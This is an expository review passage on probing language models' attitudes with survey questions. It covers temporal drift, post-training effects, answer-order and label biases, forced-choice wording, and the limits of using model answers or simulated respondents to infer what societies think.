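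A country's position on a map averages over several questions, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. In *ChronoCulture* (2026), Saha, Khurana and colleagues looked at single questions instead. They built 10,360 pairs, each consisting of one survey question asked in the same country in two different years. The pairs cover 72 countries from 1985 to 2022 and come from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, which repeats topics such as religion and family about once a decade.

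The researchers compared all the answers, not just the most common one. In Bangladesh, 70.1% of respondents called army rule "very bad" in 1996, and 38.9% did in 2018. "Very bad" was the most common answer both times, so comparing only the top answers would show no change. The most common answer also stayed the same in about two thirds of the pairs in which opinion had shifted.

Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.3-70B, predicted the percentages for each year. A model may also predict badly because it has little information about a country from any period. To reduce this problem, Saha and colleagues removed the quarter of question-country combinations for which each model's undated prediction was furthest from every survey.

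In 80% to 87% of the remaining pairs with a shift in opinion, a model's predictions for the two years were both closer to the same year's survey. For example, its predictions for 1996 and 2018 might both be closer to the 2018 results. Each prediction was closer to its own year's survey in only 9% to 15% of the pairs. The models' predictions were not consistently closer to the newer survey either. For Llama, both predictions were closer to the older survey in 39.8% of pairs and to the newer one in 43.2%.

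The figure of 80% to 87% somewhat exaggerates how static the models are. If real support rose from 40% to 46% and a model predicted 50% and 56%, it would get the change exactly right, but both predictions would be closer to 46% than to 40%. Most of the pairs have small shifts like this. For the largest shifts, where this problem matters less, the figure is still between 67% and 79%.

The size of the predicted changes confirms that the models underestimate large shifts in opinion. For the largest shifts, between 10% and 33% of the predictions were identical for the two years. Where the predictions differed, they usually changed in the right direction, but the median change was between 26% and 40% of the real one. All six models also predicted a noticeable change in about a third of the pairs where opinion had been stable. Daryani and colleagues, using different models and a different measure,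 also found too little change for changing countries and too much for stable ones.

Naming the year improved between 20% and 44% of predictions and made a similar share worse. It clearly helped only in predicting the older year where opinion had shifted most, and it reduced the distance from the survey there by just 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Where opinion had changed little, a researcher would have had more accurate predictions by using the undated one for both years.

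Regional differences appeared mainly when opinion changed. When attitudes were stable, the models' answers to World Values Survey questions were approximately right for both years in 71% to 73% of pairs for Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. When attitudes shifted greatly, the figure was 35% for Western countries and 16% for the Middle East and North Africa. One possible reason is that a model can learn a stable attitude from one period's text but needs text from both before and after a change to learn that change, and such text is scarcer for countries that contribute little to the corpus. Saha and colleagues did not test this explanation.

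### Closest to the newest wave

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared models' answers with human responses to 75 questions included in three waves of the World Values Survey (2005–2009, 2010–2014 and 2017–2022). GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closest to the newest wave. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the people who rate models' answers in post-training live now, or because the internet has more recent text than old text. They did not test either explanation.

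Their choice of countries may have contributed to the result. They used the newest wave to select countries, keeping only those that a model matched nearly as well as, or slightly better than, the average of all human answers did. Selecting countries for a good match in one wave makes that wave more likely to be the best match. For GPT-5, the selection left Argentina, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Uruguay, a small and unrepresentative part of the 66 countries and regions in the newest wave.

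A model's answers can also be closest to the newest survey wave for reasons unrelated to when the model was trained. Suppose that approval of divorce in a country rose from 30% to 40% to 50% over three waves, and that a model always answers 80%. The newest wave is the closest, but it is still 30 points away. The cause could be a fixed liberal lean that would have been just as strong in a model trained ten years earlier. Wherever opinion has moved in the direction models lean, the newest wave will tend to be the closest.

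### Whether the results conflict

The three studies are easier to reconcile than their summaries suggest, because the average distance across countries can be smallest for the newest wave even when most individual countries are closer to an older one. The distances in this table are invented.

| | Distance from newest wave | Distance from older wave |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Country B | 0.12 | 0.11 |
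| Country C | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The newest survey wave is closer on average, but the older wave is closer in two of the three countries. Daryani and colleagues found both patterns in one set of answers. Their averages agree with Liu and colleagues' result, and their matches for individual countries resemble those in *ChronoCulture*, where undated predictions were closest to the newest survey in 46% to 48% of cases.

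That share is only slightly better than chance. For questions with exactly two surveys, Llama's undated predictions matched the newer one in 54.6% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. For questions with three or more, they matched the newest in 36.3% of cases, compared with 30.9% by chance. Together, the studies suggest that models slightly favour recent opinion and tend to give similar answers for different years. They don't show that a model's answers reflect opinion in any particular year, including the cutoff year.

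The studies by Daryani and colleagues and Saha and colleagues also reveal little about what the models themselves favour, because they used described-population probes, which test how well a model describes a population's opinions. A model could describe Turkish opinion in 1999 and 2018 perfectly and still give the same answer of its own whichever year the prompt mentioned. It could also describe both years badly while its own answers changed with every new release.

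Liu and colleagues' default prompt named no country, but it told the model to base the percentages on how "humans may respond". It therefore also asked for a description of people, though a very vague one, and not for the model's own answers. This makes the evidence on value lock indirect even for the claim about models. It shows that models are poor at describing how attitudes have changed, which could mislead a reader who asks about a country's history, but it doesn't directly show that models' own answers reflect old attitudes.

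Daryani and colleagues add that a model may contain more information about the past than a simple prompt brings out. Their results, like those of Saha and colleagues, come from prompts that name a year. Adding examples from the period to the prompt may not be enough either. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-4o such examples, its imitations of early twentieth-century prose still sounded modern. Further training on passages from the period worked much better.

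### Models that differ only in their cutoff

Comparing an old commercial model with a new one can't show whether a model's attitudes follow its training cutoff. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, for example, differ in cutoff, size, mix of training text and post-training. If the newer model's answers are more favorable to some practice, any of these differences could be the reason.

A better test would use models that differ only in when their training text ends. Researchers could train ten models of the same design, one on text ending in each year from 2015 to 2024, and keep the amount of text and the shares of languages, sources and kinds of writing the same. They would ask each model for its own answers, without naming a population or a year. The questions should cover some attitudes that rose steadily, some that reversed and some that stayed flat, in a country with frequent surveys. The United States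 would be suitable, because the General Social Survey has asked Americans many of the same questions since 1972.

If a model's answers reflect the attitudes of its time, they should follow the surveys from one cutoff to the next. Suppose that support for some view rose by 1 point a year and that the models' answers also rose by 1 point for each later cutoff, but always stayed 5 points below the survey of the same year. That would fit training text with an average age of five years, although a constant lean against the view would produce the same gap. The attitudes that reversed direction would help to separate the two explanations, because only old text would delay the turning point. If the answers stayed the same across all ten cutoffs while the public changed, the date of the text would matter little for those attitudes.

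Thomas and colleagues have already trained small models on web pages from single crawl years, and researchers could compare the probabilities that these models give to sentences for and against a view. Models this small may respond too erratically for researchers to detect a change of a few points, and a page's crawl year is only a rough guide to when it was written.

OLMo2 allows an easier test because versions from different points in its training are available. Its developers finished pretraining with a smaller, more carefully selected set of texts. The year implied by its verbs then moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. Researchers could ask the versions from before and after this stage the same attitude questions. The final texts also differed from the earlier ones in quality and subject, so a change in the answers would not prove that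 the texts' dates caused it. But if the attitudes stayed the same while the implied year moved by two years, it would be hard to argue that a model's attitudes simply follow its most recent text.

Each of these tests should include the models before and after identical post-training. If the base models' answers varied with the training cutoff but the post-trained models' answers didn't, the attitudes users encounter would depend more on the people and rules behind post-training than on the date of the training text.

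## How later training and the form of the question change the answer

Suppose a base model reproduces its corpus perfectly and gives "yes" a probability of 65%. The assistant that developers build from it may answer yes 98% of the time, and a researcher who lists the options in another order may get 80%. Both changes are part of M − T, the difference between a model's answer and the opinions in its training text, and neither depends on who wrote that text or when.

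### How post-training shifts and narrows answers

Post-training usually starts with examples of good answers, and the choice of examples affects the stances a model takes. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed the stances of small Llama and Qwen models through post-training and found that most of the change came very early, while the models were learning from examples. Training one Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, changed its probability of taking a neutral stance by 0.38. Models trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, tended more towards supportive stances. The same base model changed differently depending on the examples, so its pretraining corpus can't explain the difference. Liu, Xu and colleagues also shifted their models' answers by varying only which group's opinions the examples contained.

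Next come ratings. In a common version of this training, developers reward the model for answers that score well and penalise it for moving away from its earlier answers. If the training reached its optimum, the odds of one answer over another would be

new odds = old odds × e^(d/β)

where d is the difference between the two answers' scores, and a smaller β means a weaker penalty. The scores usually come from a program fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. If 75% of raters prefer the yes answer, d is the logarithm of 75/25, or ln 3. With β at 1/3, training multiplies the odds by 3³, or 27. The base model's 65% corresponds to odds of 1.86 to 1, which become about 50 to 1, or 98%. A quarter of the raters disagreed, but their disagreement has almost vanished from the answers. If 75% had preferred no, the share of yes would have dropped to about 6%. Ratings can therefore shift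 an answer and narrow it at the same time.

This could explain why Durmus and colleagues' model gave an answer that no plausible mix of nationalities produces. A strong economy was preferred by 41.2% of Americans, but the model's figure was 1.35%. Going from the first figure to the second means dividing the odds by about 51. If β were 1/3, that would take 79% of raters preferring a good democracy. This is only a possible explanation, because ratings don't always have the effect the formula describes. More training on ratings had little effect on whose opinions that model resembled, and this stage also hardly changed the models' stances in the *Value Drifts* experiments.

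Some developers also write principles, such as treating both sides of a political dispute fairly, and have a model score answers against them. The same formula applies, but d now depends on the principle and on how the scoring model interprets it. A principle that favours neutrality raises the odds of "it depends" in every language, even where few speakers would choose that answer.

### Answering as a person and describing a population

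The best test of post-training compares an assistant with the base model it came from. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) did this for three pairs of open models, using 59 questions on economic inequality that Pew asked Americans in September 2019. Each model did two tasks. In the first, it answered each question 100 times in its own words, as an American or as a member of one of six groups, such as Democrats or Protestants. To answer as a Democrat, for example, a base model continued an interview in which the participant had just said "I am a Democrat", while an assistant was instructed to answer as one. Another model then sorted the answers into Pew's four options. In the second task, the models estimated what percentage of the group had chosen each option.

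The table shows the share of answers that would have to change to match the survey, averaged over all Americans and the six groups.

| Model pair | Base, sampled answers | Assistant, sampled answers | Base, stated percentages | Assistant, stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

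When the models answered as individuals, every base model was closer to people than its assistant was. When they stated percentages, the assistants were closer in two of the three pairs and about level with the base model in the third. Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base model, came closest of all on the percentage task, at 0.142.

Giving every option 25% would score 0.271 on this measure, so the base models' sampled answers were hardly better than equal shares. They did clearly better on a measure that also counts how far along the scale each answer would have to move (0.415 to 0.457 steps, against 0.582 for equal shares). The assistants' sampled answers were worse than equal shares on the first measure, largely because the assistants repeated themselves. Their answers to the same question had 8 to 14 times as much overlap in word pairs as the base models' answers, even though Grief-Albert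 and colleagues had made the assistants' sampling more random.

Post-training also widened the differences between groups. Differences among the six groups were about 70% of their real size in the base models' answers and about twice their real size in the assistants' answers. Ma and colleagues likewise found exaggerated contrasts in musical taste when assistants played American listeners.

Part of the gap may come from the prompts. The assistants had to give "the response that a person with the following attribute would give", which invites a typical answer, while the base models had no such instruction. Base models also did better when Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the probabilities of option letters in smaller Qwen models, but the prompts differed there too. One explanation is the Assistant character that Marks and colleagues describe. An assistant that plays a Democrat is a character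 playing another character, and its answers may lose some variety as a result. A simpler explanation is that post-training makes all output less varied, and the experiment can't separate the two. It also can't test whether the pattern holds for the largest commercial models, because their developers don't release the base versions.

An assistant's answer can also depend on how it is measured. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, had three large open assistants answer World Values Survey questions as typical members of 66 countries and regions. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each option letter, and separately asked the model to write a percentage for each option. The two methods gave different most likely answers on 37% of questions.

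The written percentages matched the survey better than the letter probabilities did, scoring 0.843 to 0.875 compared with 0.765 to 0.804 on Santurkar and colleagues' scale, where 1 is a perfect match. But they were no better overall at identifying the country's most common answer. Their advantage was in the spread of answers, which Liu and colleagues measured from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (every option is equally common). People's answers averaged 0.77, the written percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and the letter probabilities 0.17 to 0.51.

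A good score for written percentages is therefore weak evidence of what the model will answer when it has to choose. Liu and colleagues suggest mixing the two distributions. Across six models, including GPT-4.1, the mixture agreed with the model's own top answer 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the written percentages. However, the mixture was slightly further from the survey results, at a distance of 33.8% compared with 28.8%.

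### The pull of the letter A

Option letters have another problem, which affects both base models and assistants. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. They compared the models' answers with those that about 3.2 million people gave in 2019. These models are now old, but many of the best-known rankings of whose opinions models share are based on models from the same generation.

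Americans divide almost evenly when the survey asks their sex, and nearly all those asked whether they have given birth in the past year say no. A model that had learned these frequencies would split its probability between the two options on the first question and put nearly all of it on "no" on the second. Instead, each base model spread its probability about as widely on one question as on the other. The spread depended much more on the model's size than on the question.

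The reason was that the models responded to the labels. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the answers among the letters and measured how much more often a model chose "A" than it would by chance:

A-bias = share of "A" over all orders − 1/number of options

A model that always picks "A" from two options has an A-bias of 0.5, and one that responds only to the content has an A-bias of 0. Every model had a substantial A-bias, which was strongest in the smaller models and remained after post-training. It also persisted when "A" wasn't listed first, so the letter itself had an effect.

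To remove the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged the answers over up to 5,000 orders per question. The base models then gave nearly equal probability to every answer on every question. A model can produce this result by strongly preferring one label and ignoring the answers themselves. If it gives "A" a probability of 0.9 whatever "A" stands for, "yes" gets 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, which averages to 0.5.

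The assistants' averaged answers varied more from question to question but in most cases were no closer to the census. Post-training clearly brought the answers closer only among the larger models. GPT-4 matched the census best, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split among the options on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model has no sex, income or health insurance, so near-random answers to questions about them are perhaps to be expected. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reanalysed the opinion surveys used by Santurkar and colleagues and by Durmus and colleagues. There, too, a model's match with a group depended mostly on how evenly the group's own answers were divided. Three large Llama assistants were exceptions on the American polls before shuffling.

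### Whom a coin-flipping model resembles

The link between evenness and a good match follows from arithmetic. Suppose group X splits 50/50 on a yes-or-no question and 90% of group Y say yes. The table shows how far four models are from each group, in percentage points.

| Model's share of yes | Distance from X | Distance from Y |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin flip) | 0 | 40 |
| 65% | 15 | 25 |
| 70% | 20 | 20 |
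| 100% | 50 | 10 |

Because X is evenly split, the coin-flipping model matches it perfectly, and would do so even if members of Y had written the model's entire corpus. A model that has partly learned Y's opinion and answers yes 65% of the time still looks more like X. Noise in a model's answers therefore makes it resemble divided groups. An overconfident model, which always gives its most likely answer, looks most like whichever united group shares that answer.

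Answers spread evenly over the options can also resemble those of a real group whose members disagree with one another. On the 59 questions in *Emulate or Estimate?*, an even split is 0.235 away from the answers of very conservative Americans and 0.343 away from those of very liberal ones, because the liberals agree with one another more. A program that picked options at random would therefore look conservative. In *Speak vs. Know*, the percentages one assistant gave when no country was named matched Mongolia second best out of 66 countries and regions. The model had seen almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers are spread nearly evenly over the options.

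Averages can mislead in a similar way, because random answers on a scale from 1 to 5 average 3. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all the countries it studied lay close together near the middle of most scales. A model that responded to labels instead of content would produce the same pattern, so it may not reflect cultural moderation.

Santurkar and colleagues found that the base models they tested were nearest to moderates, people on low incomes, Protestants and Catholics. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, these are the ideological, income and religious groups whose answers are closest to random, so the models could have ended up nearest to them by answering almost at random, whatever was in the corpus. They suspect that the later shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy Americans could also be an artefact. That is less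 convincing for text-davinci-003, because it matched liberals' most common answers much better than their full range of opinion, and random answering would not produce that pattern.

### Forced choices and open answers

A survey question also limits which answers count. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied a popular online test with 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. When they gave ten chatbots the options without requiring a choice, four never picked one, and even the chatbot that picked most often didn't do so for about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 replies that didn't pick an option, 95 said the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63 argued for both sides. Few people answer surveys this way, and the habit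 most likely comes from post-training.

Most researchers who had used the test added an instruction to pick an option. With that instruction, small changes in wording changed the result. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such rewordings, it gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, and a Mistral model did so for 14. Rewording could shift a model's overall political position by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test.

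Röttger and colleagues then had the two models write short pieces, such as blog posts, that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements and Mistral on 23, and neither model switched the other way on any statement. This one-sided pattern looks more like a tendency to agree with statements in a questionnaire, or to disagree with them in an essay, than a change of ideology. If so, a model's apparent politics depend partly on how many of a test's statements are left-wing.

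In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) extended these tests to stronger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked five models 180 opinion questions while reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between 15 countries' answers to the same questions. Changing the format could therefore move a model's answers further than the typical difference between a country such as Brazil, Jordan or Japan and the average of all 15.

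Khan and colleagues also retested the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. When they added "no preference" as a midpoint, it chose that option for every pair of the 11 countries. They conclude that such preferences largely result from how researchers ask the question.

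That goes a little too far. A person with a slight bias might also choose "no preference" when offered it, and a developer could easily train a model to do so. The result shows that GPT-4o doesn't state unequal values when it can avoid them, but the lean may still appear in tasks without a neutral option, such as choosing one of two applicants for a flat. Because the two experiments measured different things, anyone making a claim about GPT-4o's preferences should specify which of the two they mean.

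Even the way a researcher gets an answer from the model can determine the conclusion. The Mistral model Libovický tested came close to American averages when he sampled many answers, with a squared difference of 0.022. When he took only the most likely word at each step, the same model and prompt gave a squared difference of 0.188, nearly three times the largest between any two countries in his comparison.

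### Whether newer models still do this

Studies from 2026 still find order effects, mostly in small models. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found them on opinion questions in all three of its models, which have 7 to 12 billion parameters. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved a smaller model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. That model favoured options near the end of the list, so researchers can't correct for order by assuming every model prefers "A".

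The evidence for larger models is less direct. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current assistants, including those that reason before answering, still lean heavily towards yes or towards no regardless of the question. Its questions test logic, and a model may behave differently when asked for an opinion.

According to a review by Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) in *GYROval*, Meyer and colleagues gave 56 assistants psychological tests in which some statements express a trait and others its opposite. People who agree with the first kind tend to disagree with the second, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82. In the models, the correlations were positive, from +0.61 to +0.81. Models that agreed more with one statement also agreed more with its opposite, so their scores mostly measured a tendency to agree.

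None of these studies repeats the census test on the strongest models of 2026. Sensitivity to labels and order has clearly not disappeared, but it is unknown how much remains in models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

### What survives a change of method

Some preferences survive rewording, which counts in favor of these probes. When Röttger and colleagues reworded the prompts for two models, both stayed in the test's left-libertarian quarter, and on some statements they gave the same answer to every prompt. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by David Rozado that models' political views lean in the same direction on different tests.

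In *GYROval*, a newer study, Didenko and colleagues wrote 224 situations, each with two defensible courses of action, and gave them to 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the topic or the role the model played sometimes moved scores by more than a fifth of the scale, but the models kept roughly the same ranking. The ranking also held for the 11 models they tested in Russian and with different amounts of randomness. So the claim that one model is more secular than another may be safer than the claim that either is as secular as Sweden.

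Didenko and colleagues always presented each situation's two options in the same order. In 129 of the 141 situations where they could classify the options automatically, the option that raised a model's score came second. A model that favours second options would therefore score high on every topic and in both languages, and its rank would look stable. They mention a pilot study that found no large order effect, but they no longer have its details.

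A different prompt can also partly restore the missing correlations between a model's answers. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and five other models, all since replaced, a 57-item questionnaire about what matters in life. In people, some values go together, such as independence and a taste for novelty, while others conflict. With a plain prompt, the models' answers did not reproduce these correlations. When the prompt told the model to answer as a person who cares about, say, obeying all rules, the correlations came much closer to the human ones. The models had evidently learned which values go together. But the researchers chose the mix of people, and the prompts described the same values that the questionnaire measures.

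Asking a model to estimate the whole distribution of a population's answers avoids much of the trouble with answer letters and repeated answers. But this tests how the model describes a population, so the results can be more accurate about people without revealing more about the model's own preferences.

Two findings hold under more than one method. Assistants' individual answers vary less than people's do, whether researchers read the probabilities of option letters or collect free text. Assistants also describe a population more accurately when they estimate the percentage choosing each answer than when they answer as its members, both on Pew's American questions and on the World Values Survey. But the group or country a model most resembles can change with the order of the options, the handling of the neutral option or the scoring method. Before attributing such a resemblance to the training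 corpus, researchers need to check whether it would also appear if every option were chosen equally often.

An experiment on one family of open models could separate the effects of later training from those of question format. Olmo's developers publish versions from several points in training, so researchers could put the same attitude questions to the base model, the version trained on examples and the final assistant. They would test each version with the answer options in every order, with and without a neutral option, with statements and their opposites, and with free-text answers. They would also randomly assign a few thousand people to the same formats to measure how much each change affects human answers. If the human group closest to the model changed between training stages but stayed the same across formats, post-training would be the cause. If it changed with the format within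 a single version, the ranking of groups would mostly reflect the questionnaire. Commercial models would still need the format tests, which anyone with access to the models could run without seeing their training data.

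## What a probe result can show about a society

If a model keeps choosing the same option regardless of the order of the options, the wording and the scoring method, the preference comes from the model rather than the questionnaire. To attribute that preference to a society, a researcher still has to show that the model reflects its training text, that the text reflects its writers' preferences, and that the writers represent the rest of the society.

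### The chain of inference

A headline about what "AI reveals" usually rests on the first of these claims and asserts the last:

1. The model chose X under this prompt.
2. The model tends to choose X.
3. Its training text favours X.
4. The people who wrote the text favoured X.
5. The society favours X.

| Inference | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| From one choice to a tendency | Repeated answers under other orders, wordings and tasks | The format produced the choice |
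| From the tendency to the training text | The base model's answers, and a count of passages for and against X | Post-training created or exaggerated the tendency |
| From the text to its writers | A survey of the writers | They wrote to sell, entertain or please an audience, or a machine wrote the text |
| From the writers to the society | A dated survey of a random sample of the society | The writers differ from other people, or wrote long ago |

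A probe supplies evidence only for the first inference, and often not enough. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) collected 32 million simulated answers about political attitudes from ten open models, using eight methods of getting an answer. They also tested four versions of the answer options, written as words or letters and listed in the original or reverse order. When they read answers from the probabilities of the first token, the largest models' agreement across the four versions was only 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they restricted the models to writing one of the valid options, agreement rose to 0.74.

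Uncertainty also compounds across the four inferences. If each has an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are right is only 41% (0.8⁴). The society may still favour X when one of them is wrong, because errors can cancel out, but then the probe result isn't a good reason to think so.

A researcher can skip the middle of the chain by comparing the model's answers with a survey of the society, but for the questions in that survey, the researcher already has people's answers. A question that nobody has put to people is harder, because the researcher has to argue that a match on other questions will carry over to it.

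### Rewriting a headline

In an invented example, a newspaper reports, "Most Poles now put career before family, AI reveals." A research firm had asked one chatbot 100 times, in Polish, whether career or family matters more in life, and the chatbot chose career 78 times.

Career always came first in the list. When the firm swaps the options and asks another 100 times, the chatbot chooses career 58 times, so the average across both orders is 68%. The chatbot does tend to choose career, at least with this wording.

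Suppose the developer has published the base model, and it chooses career 52% of the time over both orders. Post-training then accounts for 16 of the 18 points above an even split, and the training text leans towards career only slightly, if at all. Suppose also that many of the Polish passages in favour of careers come from recruitment sites, so they show little about what their writers prefer. The people who write Polish web pages are also not a random sample of Poles, and the pages were written over fifteen years, so they can't show what Poles prefer now.

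The data would support the headline "Chatbot picks career over family in two thirds of answers in Polish." The article should name the model version and the month, give both figures (78 and 58 out of 100), and mention that the firm did not ask any Poles. The story may still be worth printing, since the chatbot's preference for career could affect Poles who ask it for advice.

The firm might add a margin of error of about 6 points for its 200 answers. That margin describes how much the chatbot's answers would vary if the firm repeated the same two prompts. With 20,000 answers, the margin would shrink to 0.6 points, but if 40% of Poles actually chose career, the chatbot would still be 28 points off. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) make the same point about silicon samples in *Probable but Not Valid*: the model's error is a bias, so adding synthetic respondents doesn't reduce it, and the usual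 standard errors don't include it.

### Simulated Koreans and real ones

Researchers usually compare models with a society using described-population probes, in which the prompt specifies whose opinions the model should give. That instruction gives the model an advantage over the chatbot in the headline.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave six models 640 fictional Korean profiles, balanced by sex, age, education and region. For each profile, the model chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions about the environment and the low birth rate. Jang and colleagues compared the results with two national surveys of about 3,000 people each.

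The models' percentages differed from the surveys' by an average of 23 to 31 points. GPT-6-sol, at 31 points, was no closer than the older GPT-4.1-mini, at 30. The table shows how often GPT-6-sol chose the first of two positions on four of the questions, with and without a profile.

| Positions | No profile | Full profile | Koreans surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting to climate change, or switching to renewables | 1% | 97% | 70% |
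| Renewable-energy technology, or recycling technology | 100% | 12% | 51% |
| Environmental protection, or economic growth | 100% | 90% | 68% |
| Tax benefits for families, or cash support | 0% | 11% | 56% |

The profiles reduced GPT-6-sol's average gap over all eight questions from 41 points to 31. But on the first two questions in the table, they overshot the human figure, moving the model's answers from one extreme almost to the other.

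Koreans were fairly evenly divided on these questions, with between 51% and 70% choosing the first position. A model that gave every position 50% would have been only about 9 points from the surveys, so much of the gap comes from overconfidence. GPT-6-sol also favoured the majority position on only five of the eight questions, and no model did so on more than six.

The survey respondents had ranked options from longer lists, and Jang and colleagues converted their answers into a choice between two. To check whether this conversion caused the gap, they gave GPT-6-sol the original questionnaire. On the seven questions they could compare, the gap was 31 points, compared with 29 for the two-way choice. In a smaller American test with five questions, GPT-6-sol's answers differed from Pew's results by 33 points.

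The personas were no better at reproducing differences between groups. Across 110 comparisons of two groups, such as men and women, GPT-6-sol's personas differed in the same direction as the real groups 49 times and in the opposite direction 51 times. The other ten were ties.

Jang and colleagues also used a 2017 debate in which a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. They gave each model the age, sex, province, occupation and party of 498 people from the first survey. Among panel members who took a side, 57% initially wanted construction to resume. The models' figures ranged from 29% to 89%. But when two real groups clearly differed, the models usually identified the more supportive one. The profiles included each person's party, which may have helped.

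After a simulated debate, a majority of the simulated participants in all six models favored stopping construction, while 59.2% of the real panel wanted to resume it. Yet all six models correctly stated the panel's recommendation when Jang and colleagues asked for it directly. A model can therefore have information about a public decision and still simulate a public that decides the opposite.

### A country's attitudes and its reputation

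Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, examined which part of a description brings a model's answers closer to a population's. Two small open models answered 42 questions as if they were respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. For each question, Wang compared the simulated country averages with the real ones.

When the profiles gave only gender, age and year of birth, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. Adding other details, such as education, income and politics, did not consistently improve it, and the models could barely predict individuals. On some questions they ranked the countries backwards until the prompt described the ends of the answer scale in words.

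A correlation of 0.52 doesn't show whether the models learned what people in each country think. Wang points out that a country's name could also prompt the models to repeat what others say about the country, and that agreement with national averages can't distinguish the two. For example, people's ratings of a nation's character tend to agree with one another even when they differ from the measured traits of its inhabitants. So even a correct answer about a society doesn't prove how the model arrived at it.

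Wang also estimated each country's answers by averaging its neighbours' survey results, without any language model. These estimates were more accurate than those from every version of the simulation, and they ranked the countries about as well. A model's match with a country is therefore impressive only if it is closer than an estimate based on neighbouring countries.

### Averages, links and reliability

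Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested more than averages. They used answers from 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 questions about their work and their attitudes to change. They gave 47 generative models the profiles of 100 of these people, then scored similarity to the full human sample from 0 to 1. The score combined five measures, which covered the distribution of answers, the correlations between answers, reliability, one indirect relationship and differences between groups.

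The language models scored between 0.510 and 0.813, with a median of 0.695. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.886. A statistical model that generates artificial respondents from the answer patterns of the other 163 people scored 0.824, about the same as the best language model.

The typical language model made its simulated employees too consistent. The average correlation between two questions was 0.36 for the median model, compared with 0.25 for the same 100 people. Reliability, which measures how closely answers to the questions on one scale agree, was 0.88 compared with 0.81. The simulated employees contradicted themselves less than real ones do, so the higher reliability is a flaw here, although survey researchers normally welcome it. Many models also produced relationships that the human data lacked. In seven tests where the human data showed no clear indirect effect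 of one attitude on another, the median model showed an effect in two and GPT-5.4-mini in six.

In five of ten product lines, the latest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and the latest release did not score clearly higher in any of the ten. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė treat this result as exploratory. They suggest one possible explanation, that post-training favours moderate answers.

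The total score can't reliably rank the best models against people in samples this small. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored everything against the 100 employees alone, a second group of 100 real employees averaged only 0.79, and eight models scored higher. The answer distributions still separated people from models, since the second human group scored 0.99 and none of the language models scored above 0.90.

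Even a perfect score would not have supported a claim about Lithuania, because the 263 employees were a non-random online sample and the questions were about work, not national values.

### Models that start from human answers

Models match a group's opinions better when they receive people's answers as well as a description. Argyle and colleagues had hoped that a description would be enough.

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained four base models on 3,229 Pew questions and the percentage of people in each of 22 American groups who chose each answer. They tested the models on Pew questions about other topics. For the largest model, Llama-3-70B, the average distance from the groups' real answers fell from 0.138 to 0.094. Giving every option an equal share would have produced a distance of 0.178, and chance variation between samples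 of real people produces one of 0.031. Suh and colleagues report an improvement of 32% to 46% across models, although the distances they list for this test give 32% to 40%.

The improvement carried over to questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs, and to age groups that were missing from the training data. The models had therefore learned something more general than a list of answers. But Llama-3-70B's predictions were still about three times as far from the real answers as chance variation would explain.

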